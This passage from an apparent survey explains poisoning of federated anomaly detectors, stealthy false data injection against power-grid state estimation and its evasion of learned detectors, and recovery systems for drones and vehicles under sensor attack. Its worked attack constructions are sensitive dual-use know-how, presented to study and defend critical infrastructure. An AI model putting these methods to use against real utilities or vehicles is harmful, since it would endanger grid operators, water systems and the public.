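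Suppose five sites send updates of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 10 for one parameter, and the site that sent 10 is dishonest. The plain average is 2.8, nearly triple the 1.0 it would be without the dishonest site. The median, the middle value, is 1.0. A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and averages the remaining three, which gives 1.03. Distance-based rules such as Krum compare whole updates and pick the one closest to its nearest neighbours, which here is one of the two at 1.0.

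All of these rules assume that honest sites resemble one another. Suppose the fifth site is honest and sends 2.0 because it pumps warm groundwater. The median and Krum both still give 1.0, so the shared detector learns almost nothing about warm groundwater and may raise false alarms at that site. The 2025 survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* adds that attackers can exploit differences among honest sites. If honest updates range from 0.5 to 2.0, a malicious update of 1.9 does not stand out.

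Nijsse and colleagues tested seven rules on ten simulated sites. Three dishonest sites inserted recorded attacks into their training data as if they were normal operation. The table shows how much recall the shared detector lost on those attacks, averaged over the runs (out of 20) in which it lost at least one percentage point.

| How the server combines updates | Dishonest updates used | Recall lost (points) | Runs with a loss |
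|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 100% | 11.7 | 11 |
| Median | 100% | 6.2 | 13 |
| Average with a size limit on updates | 100% | 8.2 | 11 |
| Trimmed mean | 34% | 7.0 | 13 |
| Lower weight for sites that resemble each other too closely | 66% | 10.6 | 8 |
| Krum | 0% | 8.4 | 3 |
| Comparison with trusted data | 22% | 2.2 | 5 |

The trimmed mean discarded two values at each end, so with three dishonest sites, one dishonest value usually got through. Krum rejected every dishonest update. Its losses come from keeping only one site's update and discarding the other nine, including honest ones.

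The best rule compares each site's update with one the server computes from its own clean data. In this experiment, the clean data came from the same plant as the sites' data, because all ten "sites" were different periods of one SWaT recording. A server for ten real utilities would need reference data that fit all of them, or it would penalise unusual sites as the other rules do.

The damage did not show in the overall score. With plain averaging, F1 was 0.771 when only honest sites took part and 0.773 when the dishonest ones were included. Even without poisoning, the detector caught only about 20% of the readings from the targeted attacks, so the experiment shows poisoning weakening a detector that was already poor at catching them.

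### Checking the data instead of the update

The same study tested a check on the training data themselves. The server excludes any site if more than 1% of its readings violate physical relations mined from clean records, such as the flow that a running pump should produce. Each site can use a cryptographic technique called a zero-knowledge proof to show that a sample of its data passes the check, without revealing any readings. The proof takes about 12 seconds to compute.

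With nine relations, the check removed 78% of the damage on average over five of the rules, even though the attackers knew the relations and altered their data to fit them. It excluded no honest site. With only five relations, having to alter the data weakened the attacks, but the check added no significant protection beyond that. The researchers added the other four relations after seeing that the first five had missed a ten-hour attack in the same recording, so the 78% is probably optimistic for new attacks.

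The check also needs enough meters. In WADI, where nobody measures the flow to each consumer, the relations covered only 3 of 14 attacks. A dishonest site could submit good data for the proof and train on other data, because the proof does not yet show which data produced the update.

Detectors that combine votes seem to withstand poisoned data better than those that average parameters. In *BRFID*, Muallem, Kausar and colleagues (2026) had three sites each train 100 decision trees on ordinary network traffic, then pooled all 300 in one detector. When one site reversed up to 60% of its labels, the accuracy of its own trees fell to 84%, but the shared detector's accuracy stayed at about 99.9% because the other sites' 200 trees outvoted the poisoned ones.

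A server with its own test data could therefore identify the dishonest site. But when the site reversed only 20% of its labels, its accuracy was still 99.8%, and an attacker who mislabelled just one rare kind of attack might be even harder to notice. Muallem and colleagues ran the experiment only once. Two dishonest sites out of three would also have had the majority.

### Keeping the next round of training clean

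A utility can slow poisoning by **waiting before it trains on new data**. If the toy tank's engineers hold back each month's readings for two months, the threshold rises every third month instead of every month, and the intruder needs a year instead of four months to hide a frozen sensor. The delay also gives the utility time to discover the break-in and discard the affected data. The security company Dragos, whose figures Nijsse and colleagues cite, found that ransomware groups spent an average of 42 days inside industrial networks in 2025, though some intruders have stayed much longer. However, waiting also makes the detector slower to adjust to seasonal changes.

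**Keeping older models running** exposes gradual changes. In the toy tank, the intruder's error in the second month is 0.65 centimetres, which is below the new threshold but above the original 0.60. Genuine drift, such as the dirty probes in SWaT would have caused, also makes the old and new models disagree. Disagreement is therefore a reason to send a technician to measure the tank by hand, but not to reject the new data automatically.

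Engineers can also **test every retrained model on trusted reference data**, a fixed set of normal records and known attacks stored where the plant's network cannot reach it. They need to compare the results attack by attack, since the federated experiment showed that a detector can lose much of its ability to recognise one attack while its F1 stays the same. If an attack is missing from the reference set, poisoning can still weaken the detector's ability to recognise it without anyone noticing.

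The records also need a **verifiable history**. If each PLC signs and timestamps its readings, engineers can tell whether anyone has since altered, reordered or reused them. Signing would expose tampering in the historian and old genuine readings spliced into new data, which the physical check almost entirely missed. It would not stop the attacker in the study by Kravchik and colleagues, who falsifies the sensor reading before it reaches the PLC, so the PLC would sign a false value.

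## False data in power-grid state estimation

Most of the detectors described so far had to learn from records how a plant's sensors relate to one another. In a power grid, engineers know many of these relations in advance because electricity follows known equations. Control centres have long used these equations to find faulty meters. But an attacker who knows the equations can choose false readings that satisfy them, so researchers added learned detectors. Other researchers then tested whether an attacker could fool those too.

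### Fitting the state to the readings

The state of a grid consists of the voltages at its buses, the junctions where lines, generators and customers meet. In the simplest model, which engineers call the DC model, the state is one number per bus, the voltage angle. It expresses how far the alternating voltage at that bus runs ahead of or behind the voltage at a reference bus. The power on a line equals the difference in angle between its two ends divided by the line's reactance, a measure of how strongly it opposes alternating current. The meter readings *z* therefore depend on the state *x* through a matrix *H*, which contains the grid's layout and reactances, plus some noise *e*:

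$$z = Hx + e$$

The control centre's computer looks for the state that fits the readings best. With *W* giving more weight to more accurate meters, the least-squares solution is

$$\hat{x} = (H^\top W H)^{-1} H^\top W z$$

Operators use this estimate to decide how much each generator should produce and to check whether the grid would survive the loss of a line.

A grid has more meters than unknown angles, so the readings can contradict one another. The residual *r* = *z* − *Hx̂* measures the contradiction. The standard test squares each meter's residual, divides it by the variance *σ*² of that meter's noise, and adds up the results:

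$$J = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{r_i^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

With *m* readings and *n* unknowns, *J* averages about *m* − *n* in normal operation. The control centre raises an alarm when *J* exceeds a threshold, set so that noise alone would trigger the alarm in, say, 5% of cases.

In a toy grid, two identical lines join a power station to a town, each with its own meter. In suitable units, the power on each line equals the angle difference *x*, so both meters measure the same quantity and *H* is a column of two ones. Both true readings are 5. If we ignore noise, the best fit for *x* is the average of the two readings.

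| Readings | Estimate | Residuals |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 (true) | 5 | 0 and 0 |
| 6 and 5 | 5.5 | 0.5 and −0.5 |
| 6 and 6 | 6 | 0 and 0 |

An attacker who falsifies only one of the two meters makes their readings contradict each other, but he can avoid this by falsifying both to match. The control centre then receives consistent readings that show the town using 12 units instead of 10.

### False data that leave the residual unchanged

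Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that the same trick works on any grid under the DC model. Suppose the attacker adds *Hc* to the readings, where *c* is any error he wants in the state. The estimate then moves from *x̂* to *x̂* + *c*, and the residual becomes

$$(z + Hc) - H(\hat{x} + c) = z - H\hat{x}$$

This residual is the same as it would be without the attack, so lowering the threshold doesn't help. In the toy grid, *c* = 1 gives *Hc* = (1, 1).

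The attacker must control every meter at which *Hc* is not zero. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks* (2020) cites the general condition that an attacker who controls any *m* − *n* + 1 meters can always find hidden false data. This leaves only *n* − 1 meters at which *Hc* must be zero, and because *c* has *n* entries, some nonzero *c* always meets that requirement. In the toy grid, the condition requires 2 − 1 + 1 = 2 meters, which is both of them.

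On a large grid, an attacker needs far fewer meters if he can choose which ones, because each angle affects only the meters near its bus. In a longer version of the paper, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) simulated the attack on a standard test grid with 300 buses and 1,122 meters. Ten meters were usually enough to put a chosen error into one angle, whereas the general condition requires more than 800.

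They also list obstacles to the attack. The attacker must know the grid's current layout, which power companies guard closely and which changes with maintenance and outages. Many meters are inside protected substations, and experienced operators might notice an odd estimate. The DC model is also inaccurate for large grids, where control centres use the nonlinear AC equations, *z* = *h*(*x*) + *e*. Hidden false data exist there too, but they take the form *h*(*x̂* + *c*) − *h*(*x̂*), so the attacker also needs to know the current state.

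### What a learned detector adds

The residual test checks only whether one set of readings fits the equations. It would accept readings that show a town using 12 units at three in the morning, even if the town has never used more than 6 at night. A detector trained on past readings can learn such load patterns and flag a state that is physically possible but unusual. Some detectors also learn which buses' readings tend to rise and fall together. *Joint Detection and Localization of Stealth False Data Injection Attacks* (Boyaci, Narimani and colleagues, 2021) uses a graph neural network for this, in which each bus exchanges information with its neighbours along the lines. The detector also indicates which buses are under attack.

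Learned detectors do very well on hidden false data of the original kind. In *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (Liu, Wu and Liu, 2026), three common classifiers reached an F1 of at least 0.96 on simulated grids with 14 and 118 buses. They had been trained on the same kind of attack they were tested on, which shifted one or two state variables by 5%.

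*Joint Sensor Deployment and Physics-Informed Graph Transformer for Smart Grid Attack Detection* (2026) reports a mean false-alarm rate of 0.3% over seven test grids with up to 200 buses. Its detector is a graph network that also checks the readings against the AC equations. If a control centre ran the detector every five minutes, that rate would produce about one false alarm a day, compared with 14 at the 5% rate common in this research.

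### Evasion within the grid equations

An attacker who wants to fool both the learned detector and the residual test cannot change the readings freely. In *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids*, Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor (2025) consider a white-box attacker whose false data passes the residual test but not the detector. The attacker then adds a further change *δ* to make the detector accept the data. To keep passing the residual test, *δ* must also have the form *H* times a vector, and it may alter only the angles that the attacker was already falsifying.

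The 14-bus grid has 54 readings but only 13 unknown angles, and in the study the attacker can falsify at most half of those angles. This leaves him only about six numbers to adjust. The more he wants to distort the estimate, the more he must alter or weaken his original attack to evade detection.

The researchers tried four fixed defences, two of them forms of adversarial training, on grids with 14, 30 and 118 buses. Accuracy on normal readings and ordinary hidden attacks stayed between 0.90 and 0.99, but none of the defences detected the evasive attacks on any of the grids. The attacker knew each defended model and kept searching until he found false data that it would accept, so the lack of detections means that these searches succeeded.

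*Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (Islam, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) tests an attacker who has neither the grid's equations nor any access to the detector. The test uses the 300-bus grid, where 87 buses have sensors. The attacker learns roughly how power and voltage vary together from past readings of the sensors he controls, then uses a neural network to produce false changes that fit this relation. The table shows how often he evaded ten learned detectors on average, and how far he distorted the estimated demand, measured as the sum of the absolute errors at all buses.

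| Sensor buses controlled | Evasion | Distortion, as a share of total demand |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 87 | 82% | 16% |
| 26 of 87 | 88% | 20% |
| 52 of 87 | 89% | 23% |
| All 87 | 78% | 31% |

The engineers had set each detector to flag about 5% of normal readings, so flagging readings at random would have caught about 5% of the attacks. The detectors caught 16%, only about three times as many, although their training data included examples of this attack. Even the best detector, which checks the AC equations, caught only 26%. The errors at different buses added up to about 4,100 megawatts when their signs were ignored, but they largely cancelled out, so the error in total demand averaged only about 30 megawatts. A control centre that checked only the total would see little wrong.

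In the same experiment, the equations hindered cruder attacks. One older method uses repeated gradient steps to change the reported power at a bus but leaves the flows on the adjoining lines unchanged. It evaded an ordinary graph network 90% of the time, but a version that checks the equations only 12% of the time. Another method replaces the readings from the attacker's sensors with synthetic ones. It passed the residual test 96% of the time when the attacker controlled every sensor, but never when the attacker controlled only some, because the synthetic readings contradicted the genuine ones next to them. Replaying some of the readings in a water network often failed for the same reason.

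Islam and colleagues tested one simulated grid with a year of demand data and did not simulate how operators would respond to the false estimate. A 16% distortion may lead operators to make a serious mistake or none, depending on which lines are close to their limits.

### Readings that fit too well

Liu, Wu and Liu studied three published attacks that do not require knowing the grid's equations. The attacker trains a neural network on the grid's past readings and uses it to replace all the readings with imitations. The residual test caught at most 5% of these attacks, no more than its false-alarm rate. The three classifiers that had scored at least 0.96 on the original kind of attack also did poorly. One scored an F1 of 0 in all six combinations of attack and grid, another scored 0 in four of them, and the third scored between 0.52 and 0.69.

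But the imitations had too little noise. In the toy grid, genuine meters might report 5.03 and 4.96, then 4.98 and 5.05. A network trained to reproduce readings with as little error as possible learns the predictable part, 5 and 5, and leaves out the noise, which it can't predict. Its false readings then agree almost perfectly, which makes the residual suspiciously small.

On the 14-bus grid, *J* had a median of 40 for normal readings, and the usual test raised an alarm above 57. The three attacks had medians of 8, 10 and 2. The researchers therefore added a lower limit and flagged any *J* outside the range from 25 to 60. This caught between 89% and 99% of the attacks on the two grids, with false alarms on about 4% of normal readings. The range check requires no attack data and takes less than a microsecond. Standard outlier detectors applied to the same residuals caught at most 6% of the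 attacks, because they flag readings far from the normal ones, and the attacks leave residuals that are too close to zero.

A control centre could add the lower limit with little effort, but it would probably not do much against a careful attacker. Someone who knew of the limit could try adding random noise to his imitations, and the study does not cover such attackers. Detection also fell to between 70% and 88% when the meters' noise was correlated or did not follow a bell curve, as may well happen in a real grid. The limit cannot catch the original attack, because adding *Hc* to genuine readings leaves their noise unchanged.

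### Securing selected meters

In the toy grid, the utility can rule out hidden false data by protecting one meter, for example with encryption and a tamper-proof housing. The attacker can't change that meter's reading, so *c* must be zero there, and because the grid has only one unknown, *c* must be zero everywhere. If the attacker changes the other reading to 6, the residuals are 0.5 and −0.5.

In general, the protected meters alone must be enough to determine the whole state. This takes at least *n* meters, or 13 of the 54 readings on the 14-bus grid. *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (2013) reduces the cost by securing only the state variables that matter most to the operator, using the cheapest set of meters it can find. Trying every combination is impractical on a large grid, so researchers also use greedy methods, which add one meter at a time. Chen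 and colleagues still describe the capital cost of such upgrades as high.

Protecting a meter can also fail to stop an attack if the estimator isn't told which meters are protected. Suppose the toy grid has a third line with a protected meter, and an attacker changes the other two readings to 6. The estimate is 5.67 and the residuals are 0.33, 0.33 and −0.67. The test raises an alarm, and the software follows the usual practice and discards the reading with the largest residual, which is the correct one. The remaining readings, 6 and 6, agree. In *Data Attacks on Power Grids*, Deka, Baldick and Vishwanath (2015) showed that such attacks need fewer meters than hidden ones and work on some grids where hidden ones are impossible. The estimator should therefore never discard a protected reading automatically.

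The results of Islam and colleagues give some idea of how partial protection combines with a learned detector. Limiting an attacker to 9 of the 87 sensor buses, which is equivalent to securing the other 78, nearly halved the distortion compared with full access, but the detectors caught the attacker no more often. Protecting meters rules out false data that leave the residual exactly unchanged, but smaller inconsistencies can still fall within the allowance for noise.

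Detection also depends on where the sensors are placed. *Joint Sensor Deployment* uses a search program to choose sensor locations while the detector trains, keeping the layouts in which the detector performs best. The paper reports detection rates up to 73% higher than those of other graph networks, and good performance when sensors fail. However, the best detector that Islam and colleagues evaded was also a graph transformer that checked the AC equations. They had placed the sensors by a separate method, so it is unknown whether joint placement would have stopped the attack.

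### Changing the lines

False data that escape detection depend on *H*, which the operator can change. Grid companies install devices on some transmission lines to steer the flow of power by adjusting the lines' reactance. In a moving-target defence, the operator changes the devices' settings every few hours so that the attacker's copy of *H* is out of date.

Suppose the operator adjusts the second line of the toy grid so that it carries only 0.8*x*, which makes the true readings 5 and 4. The attacker, still assuming the old grid, adds 1 to each, giving 6 and 5. No single *x* fits both. The best estimate is 6.10, which leaves residuals of −0.10 and 0.12, small enough that meter noise might mask them. If the operator reduces the second line to 0.5*x*, the same attack leaves residuals of −0.2 and 0.4, which are easier to notice.

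Detection also depends on how the lines are changed. If both lines went down to 0.8*x*, adding 1 to each reading would again leave no residual. Lakshminarayana and Yau (2018), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Moving-Target Defense in Power Grids*, point out that earlier proposals to change lines at random therefore cannot guarantee detection. They instead select the changes by formal criteria, and show that effective ones tend to raise the cost of generation, because operators normally set the lines to minimize it. *Analysis of Moving Target Defense Against False Data Injection Attacks* (2019) found that the increase depends heavily on which line is changed. On the 14-bus grid, one adjustment to a well-chosen line left the cost almost unchanged.

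Chen and colleagues combined line changes with learned detectors. After each change, the operator retrains a detector for the new grid and makes ten variants of it by shifting its parameters at random and training each on different attacks. The variants decide by majority vote, so the attacker has to evade most of them at once, and false data that evade one variant often fail against another. The table gives their results on the 14-bus grid for attacks designed to evade both the residual test and the original detector.

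| Defence | Recall | Extra generation cost | Preparation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten voting detectors, six with adversarial training | 0.94 | None | 64 minutes |
| Large line changes and the residual test | Above 0.99 | 1.6% | None |
| Large line changes and one retrained detector | Above 0.99 | 1.6% | 19 seconds |
| Small line changes and ten voting detectors, one with adversarial training | Above 0.99 | 0.1% | 26 minutes |

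Small line changes caught 9% of the attacks when used with the residual test alone, so the combination works much better than its parts. If the percentages from a 14-bus grid carried over, it would cut the cost of the defence from $16 million to $1 million for a utility that spends $1 billion a year on generation. These figures exclude the adjustable devices, which the researchers assume the grid already has. Preparation time matters less because the operator can train the next set of detectors before changing the lines.

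The comparison with the fixed defences, which scored 0, is somewhat unfair because they faced an attacker who knew the current model, while the attacker in the table knows only the old *H* and the old detector. Much of the difference between 0 and 0.99 therefore comes from keeping the new settings secret. An intruder inside the control centre could read them as soon as they took effect.

An attacker who learns from past readings, like the one in the study by Islam and colleagues, doesn't need *H*. Frequent line changes might still hinder him, because his records would mix readings from many settings. Neither team tested line changes against this kind of attacker.

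## Learned controllers and recovery after an attack

When a detector raises an alarm in a control centre, operators usually have some time to decide what to do. A drone that receives a false position or tilt reading may crash within seconds, so it has to respond by itself. Researchers have built recovery systems that take over after an alarm, mostly for drones and small ground vehicles. Many of these systems rely on learned models, which an attacker may also be able to mislead.

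### From the alarm back to normal operation

A recovery system typically isolates the suspect sensor, replaces its readings with a model's estimates, steers to a safe state and returns to normal operation when the attack ends. *Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which false GPS signals make a drone appear higher than it is. The controller responds by descending, and without a defence the drone would land. The paper's recovery system detects that the reported altitude does not fit the control commands, then calculates the altitude from a physical model and brings the drone back to a safe height.

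Such an estimate gets worse with time. If a drone without GPS estimates its speed with a constant error of 0.05 metres per second, its position estimate is off by 3 metres after 60 seconds. If it has to calculate its speed from its acceleration, a constant acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared puts the position estimate off by ½ × 0.01 × 60², or 18 metres, in the same time.

The drift also makes it harder to return to normal operation. In the first case, a genuine GPS reading may differ from the drone's estimate by 3 metres after a minute, so the system has to allow a difference of that size when deciding whether to trust the GPS again. It would then also accept a false reading within 3 metres of the estimate. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues say they have not yet solved the problem of when to hand control back.

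An independent position reference can limit the drift caused by false satellite signals. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) simulates signals that shift a whole swarm of drones together. The distances between the drones stay correct, so comparing them does not reveal the attack. At the fastest rate tested, 1 centimetre per second, the reported positions were wrong by 3.6 metres after 400 seconds. In the defence, some drones had an independent reference, and the others corrected their positions by measuring their distance to the rest of the swarm. This kept the error to about 0.45 metres for drones with a reference and 0.56 metres for those without one.

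### Isolating only the attacked sensors

If a recovery system can't tell which sensors an attacker has falsified, it may have to ignore them all. Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues (2022) tested a method that does this, called LQR-O, in *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks*. They falsified only two of a drone's five types of sensor, but LQR-O isolated all five and steered from the last trusted record of the drone's state. During takeoff the drone climbed to 18 metres instead of 10 because it had no current reading of its altitude. It later landed 15 metres from its destination.

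Their own system, DeLorean, continuously stores the last 15 to 19 seconds of the vehicle's state. After an alarm, a probabilistic model examines the recent errors in position, speed and tilt to find which sensors the attacker has probably falsified. DeLorean rebuilds the missing values from the stored states and keeps using the other sensors. In a similar test, the drone strayed by no more than 1.5 metres during takeoff and landed at its destination.

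The team also compared DeLorean with two model-based systems in simulation. Software-sensor recovery replaces the physical sensors' readings with predicted ones, while PID-Piper uses a learned controller to correct motor commands. The table shows the share of missions completed, with crashes in brackets.

| Sensor types attacked | Software sensors | PID-Piper | LQR-O | DeLorean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
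| 1 | 64% (20%) | 100% (0) | 90% (0) | 100% (0) |
| 2 | 20% (56%) | 20% (64%) | 84% (0) | 100% (0) |
| 3 | 0 (100%) | 0 (100%) | 84% (0) | 100% (0) |
| 4 | 0 (100%) | 0 (100%) | 82% (4%) | 88% (4%) |
| 5 | 0 (100%) | 0 (100%) | 82% (4%) | 82% (4%) |

The model-based systems mostly failed once the attacker falsified two types of sensor, because their models' errors grow with every sensor lost. DeLorean's advantage over LQR-O disappeared when all five types were false, leaving nothing to diagnose. On four real vehicles, DeLorean completed between 92% and 94% of missions without a crash, but the researchers added the false values in software, so the tests did not include real interfering signals.

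### A learned recovery policy

DeLorean assumes that the vehicle's path is free of obstacles. *SpecGuard* (Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman, 2024) drops this assumption and uses reinforcement learning to train a recovery controller that also obeys the mission's rules, such as keeping 5 metres from obstacles and staying inside a geofence (a virtual boundary). The reward during training depends on how well the vehicle follows each rule. A controller trained with a simple pass-or-fail reward broke about 25% of the rules even without an attack, while one trained with the graded reward broke none.

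In simulated attacks on one type of sensor at a time, SpecGuard completed 92% of missions, while the best of five older systems completed about 46%. SpecGuard's failed missions all ended more than 5 metres from the target, and none involved a collision. When the attacker falsified GPS and gyroscope readings together, SpecGuard failed to prevent 24% of the rule violations the attacks would have caused, compared with about 14% when the attacker targeted only one type of sensor. The researchers also flew or drove 20 missions with each of two real vehicles, and SpecGuard completed 90% of the missions on one vehicle and all of them on the other.

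DeLorean was among the systems that completed about 46% of missions in the new, harder tests, although it had completed every mission with one falsified sensor in its own tests. PID-Piper also dropped from 100% to no more than 46%, and most of the failures were collisions with obstacles.

The SpecGuard study may also have tested a weaker version of DeLorean. It describes DeLorean as passing the rebuilt readings to the vehicle's ordinary controller, but the original study used a separate recovery controller. When the researchers deliberately combined rebuilt readings with the ordinary controller, 45.8% of missions succeeded, almost exactly DeLorean's score. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how SpecGuard would perform against DeLorean's original design.

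### Replacing compromised software

An attacker can also take over part of a vehicle's software. This leaves the sensors intact but corrupts how the autopilot uses their readings. *Chameleon* (Salehi and Pattabiraman, 2026) divides an autopilot into 12 to 26 parts and trains a small neural network to imitate each one. When a monitor detects that an attacker has taken over a part, the network that imitates that part replaces it. The network only does arithmetic on a fixed set of numbers, so it is unlikely to contain the flaw the attacker exploited.

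In five simulated missions under attack, vehicles with Chameleon ended an average of 7.8 metres from their destination. Vehicles with Gecko, an older system that replaces the compromised part with fixed default values, ended 48.2 metres away. Salehi and Pattabiraman allow an error of up to 10 metres, so they count all five Chameleon missions as successes. The average error for each mission was between 5.1 and 9.6 metres, so none would have met SpecGuard's 5-metre limit.

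### When the attacker targets the recovery system

DeLorean's recovery depends on the accuracy of its stored history. If false readings change slowly, the system may store them as trusted states before the alarm and later use them to recover. In one simulated test, a gradually growing error escaped detection for about 15 seconds and took the drone 3.28 metres off course. DeLorean still recovered, and its designers consider the corruption negligible. That may be true over open ground, but near an obstacle, a deviation of that size would use up most of a 5-metre safety distance.

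An attacker may also try to keep the recovery from starting. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, designed a recovery system for adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the car ahead. They use a standard driving model in which the acceleration *F* depends on the gap *s*, the car's speed *v* and the relative speed Δ*v* of the car ahead. The trigger is based on three sensitivities:

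$$\beta_1=\frac{\partial F}{\partial s},\qquad \beta_2=\frac{\partial F}{\partial \Delta v},\qquad \beta_3=\frac{\partial F}{\partial v}$$

A sensible driver accelerates more if the gap is larger (*β*₁ > 0) or the car ahead is pulling away (*β*₂ > 0), and less if already driving fast (*β*₃ < 0). Recovery starts when any of these three *β* values falls outside its range in simulated driving without attacks. The researchers report that TRACER recovered more accurately and safely than existing methods in six attack scenarios.

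The trigger is vulnerable because it uses the reported readings. Suppose the gap is 30 metres and an attacker reports 40. If a 40-metre gap at that speed occurred in the attack-free data, the trigger stays off while the car drives closer. The limits are the smallest and largest values in those data, so one unusual but harmless moment can widen the range of false readings that won't set off the trigger.

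The learned part may have a similar gap. It learned to reconstruct the true state from readings with random noise, and that training may not have prepared it for a constant 10-metre error.

Other designs leave this problem open. Salehi and Pattabiraman acknowledge that corrupted inputs can degrade a replacement network's output, but treat attacks designed against the network as a separate field. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues propose having a language model choose a safe landing site from a drone's camera images. A separate program would verify that the site is safe and reachable. They name manipulated inputs as a challenge and have not yet evaluated the full design.

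The route a system takes to recover also matters. *Robust Recovery and Control of Cyber-physical Discrete Event Systems under Actuator Attacks* (2025) requires a recovery to avoid every state in which the attacker could interfere again. For example, a drone should not fly home past the transmitter that sent the false signals.

### How false observations mislead a learned controller

A learned controller can be a target even if it is not part of a recovery system. Suppose we use reinforcement learning to train a controller to fill the toy tank at night, when electricity is cheap. For each tank level, the controller has learned the value of each action, which is the expected total reward from taking it. The controller chooses the action with the higher value.

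| Action | True level 4.1 m | True level 4.5 m | True level 4.9 m | Worst value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump on | 9 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Pump off | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 |

If the level is 4.9 metres but an attacker reports 4.5, the controller compares its learned values of 7 and 6 and turns the pump on, and the tank overflows ten minutes later. The learned values were correct, and the controller chose correctly for the level it received.

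In 2020, Zhang and colleagues described this situation as a state-adversarial Markov decision process:

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \nu(s_t)),\qquad s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t),\qquad \nu(s_t)\in B(s_t)$$

Here *s* is the true state, *ν*(*s*) is the false state the attacker reports, and *B*(*s*) is the set of false states the attacker can choose from. The policy *π* picks the action *a* from the false state, but the plant's next state depends on the true one. Zhang and colleagues proved that for a fixed policy, finding the most harmful false observations is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. They also proved that the defender may have no policy that is best from every starting state, although an ordinary decision process always has one.

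A method from about the same time, CARRL by Everett, Lütjens and How, makes a trained controller more cautious. It considers every true state *s* that could lie behind the reported state *s̃* and picks the action whose worst value is highest:

$$a^*=\arg\max_a\ \min_{s\in B(\tilde{s})} Q(s,a)$$

*Q* is the learned value. In the example, if the reading may be wrong by up to 0.4 metres, the lowest possible value is 1 with the pump on and 5 with it off, so the controller keeps the pump off. If the reading is in fact correct, the utility misses a chance to pump with cheap electricity.

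The controller restricts the plant's operation more as the designer allows for a larger sensor error, and that allowance may have to be metres. With an allowance of 2 metres, a reading of 3 metres could mean that the tank is full, so the controller would not fill it any further.

Tests on vehicles suggest that it is better to reduce errors in false data before the data reach the policy. SpecGuard's designers trained their policy on manipulated readings, but first used the vehicle's recent history to make those readings more accurate. Without that step, the share of rule violations rose from 13.5% to 67.9%, because the policy did not cope with the variety of attacks. In the main tests, the readings were off by a constant or gradually changing amount. An attacker might do more damage by training a program against the policy, which Zhang and colleagues showed is possible in principle.

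### Attacks that pay off later

The state that a false observation leads to can matter more than any immediate harm it causes. *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (Choi, Alfeld and Ma, 2026) studies this for systems that combine several learned models. Its example is a self-driving car that has six states, such as keeping its lane, passing or parking, and uses different models in each. The attacker wants to bring the car to a particular state, such as a stop.

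In state *s*, the attacker tries to cause an action *a*† and succeeds with probability *α*. Otherwise the car chooses an action *a* as usual, with probability *P*(*a* | *s*). The chance that it moves to state *s*′ is therefore

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{1}[a^\dagger \to s'] + (1-\alpha)\sum_a P(a\mid s)\,\mathbb{1}[a \to s']$$

where each bracket counts as 1 if the action leads to *s*′ and as 0 if it doesn't. The best attack is then the solution of a standard decision problem, in which the value of an action depends on what the attacker can do in the states that follow.

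Suppose an attacker wants to stop a warehouse cart and gets one attempt at each step. The attacker can easily slow the cart down, but the models it uses at low speed are hard to fool. Sending the cart on a detour is harder, but it would then use models that are easier to fool.

| What the attacker causes | Chance of causing it | Chance of then stopping the cart | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
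| Slowing down | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Detour | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 |

The detour is the attacker's best option, with a 0.40 probability of success. A defender who tested each model separately might start by improving the one with a failure rate of 0.9, but the detour would still succeed with probability 0.40. Reducing the 0.8 probability on the detour to 0.1 instead would lower the best attack's probability of success to 0.09.

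Choi and colleagues present their paper as work in progress. They provide software that computes such attacks for a given set of states and probabilities, but report no experiments on a car or a realistic simulator, so it is unknown how much this planning would strengthen an attack on a real system. The probabilities would be hard to estimate. They also assume that a failed attempt has no effect, although in practice it might make the car take some third action. They suggest changing the states to make a system more robust, but leave this for later work.

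### Simplex and its trigger

Many of these recovery systems follow an older design called Simplex, which pairs a complex controller with a simple, verified one. The complex controller performs well but is too complicated to verify, so a monitor switches to the simple one when the system is about to become unsafe. Engineers can therefore use a learned controller without proving that it always acts safely.

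The monitor has to hand over control while the simple backup controller can still prevent an accident. Suppose a drone flies towards a wall at 10 metres per second and its backup controller can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 10 metres to stop. If false position data make the wall appear 5 metres farther away than it is, the monitor hands over 5 metres too late, and the drone hits the wall at about 7 metres per second even though the backup controller brakes as its designers proved it would.

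False data can also mislead both controllers at once. If an intruder freezes the toy tank's level reading at 3 metres, a monitor that uses this reading never hands control to the tank's simple on-off rule, which would leave the pump running anyway. The float switch at 4.8 metres still works because it does not use the reading.

In SpecGuard, a conventional controller does the normal work and a learned one takes over after an alarm, which reverses the usual roles. The learned controller can handle obstacles and geofences that a simple emergency routine would ignore, but the evidence for its safety comes from test missions instead of a proof. Gecko is closer to the original idea, but its simple default values failed in all five missions. A backup simple enough to verify may therefore be too simple to finish the mission, although it may still be good enough to stop a pump.

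### Fault or attack?

A trustworthy trigger still may not show why the readings are wrong, and the right response can depend on the cause. If a drone's gyroscope breaks, the drone should switch to its spare. If an attacker is disturbing the gyroscope with sound waves, the spare may give false readings too, so the drone should estimate its tilt from other types of sensor. Landing is a sensible response to many faults, but an attacker may want the drone to land. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues cite the Iranian government's claim that it used a cyberattack to make a US surveillance drone land in Iran.

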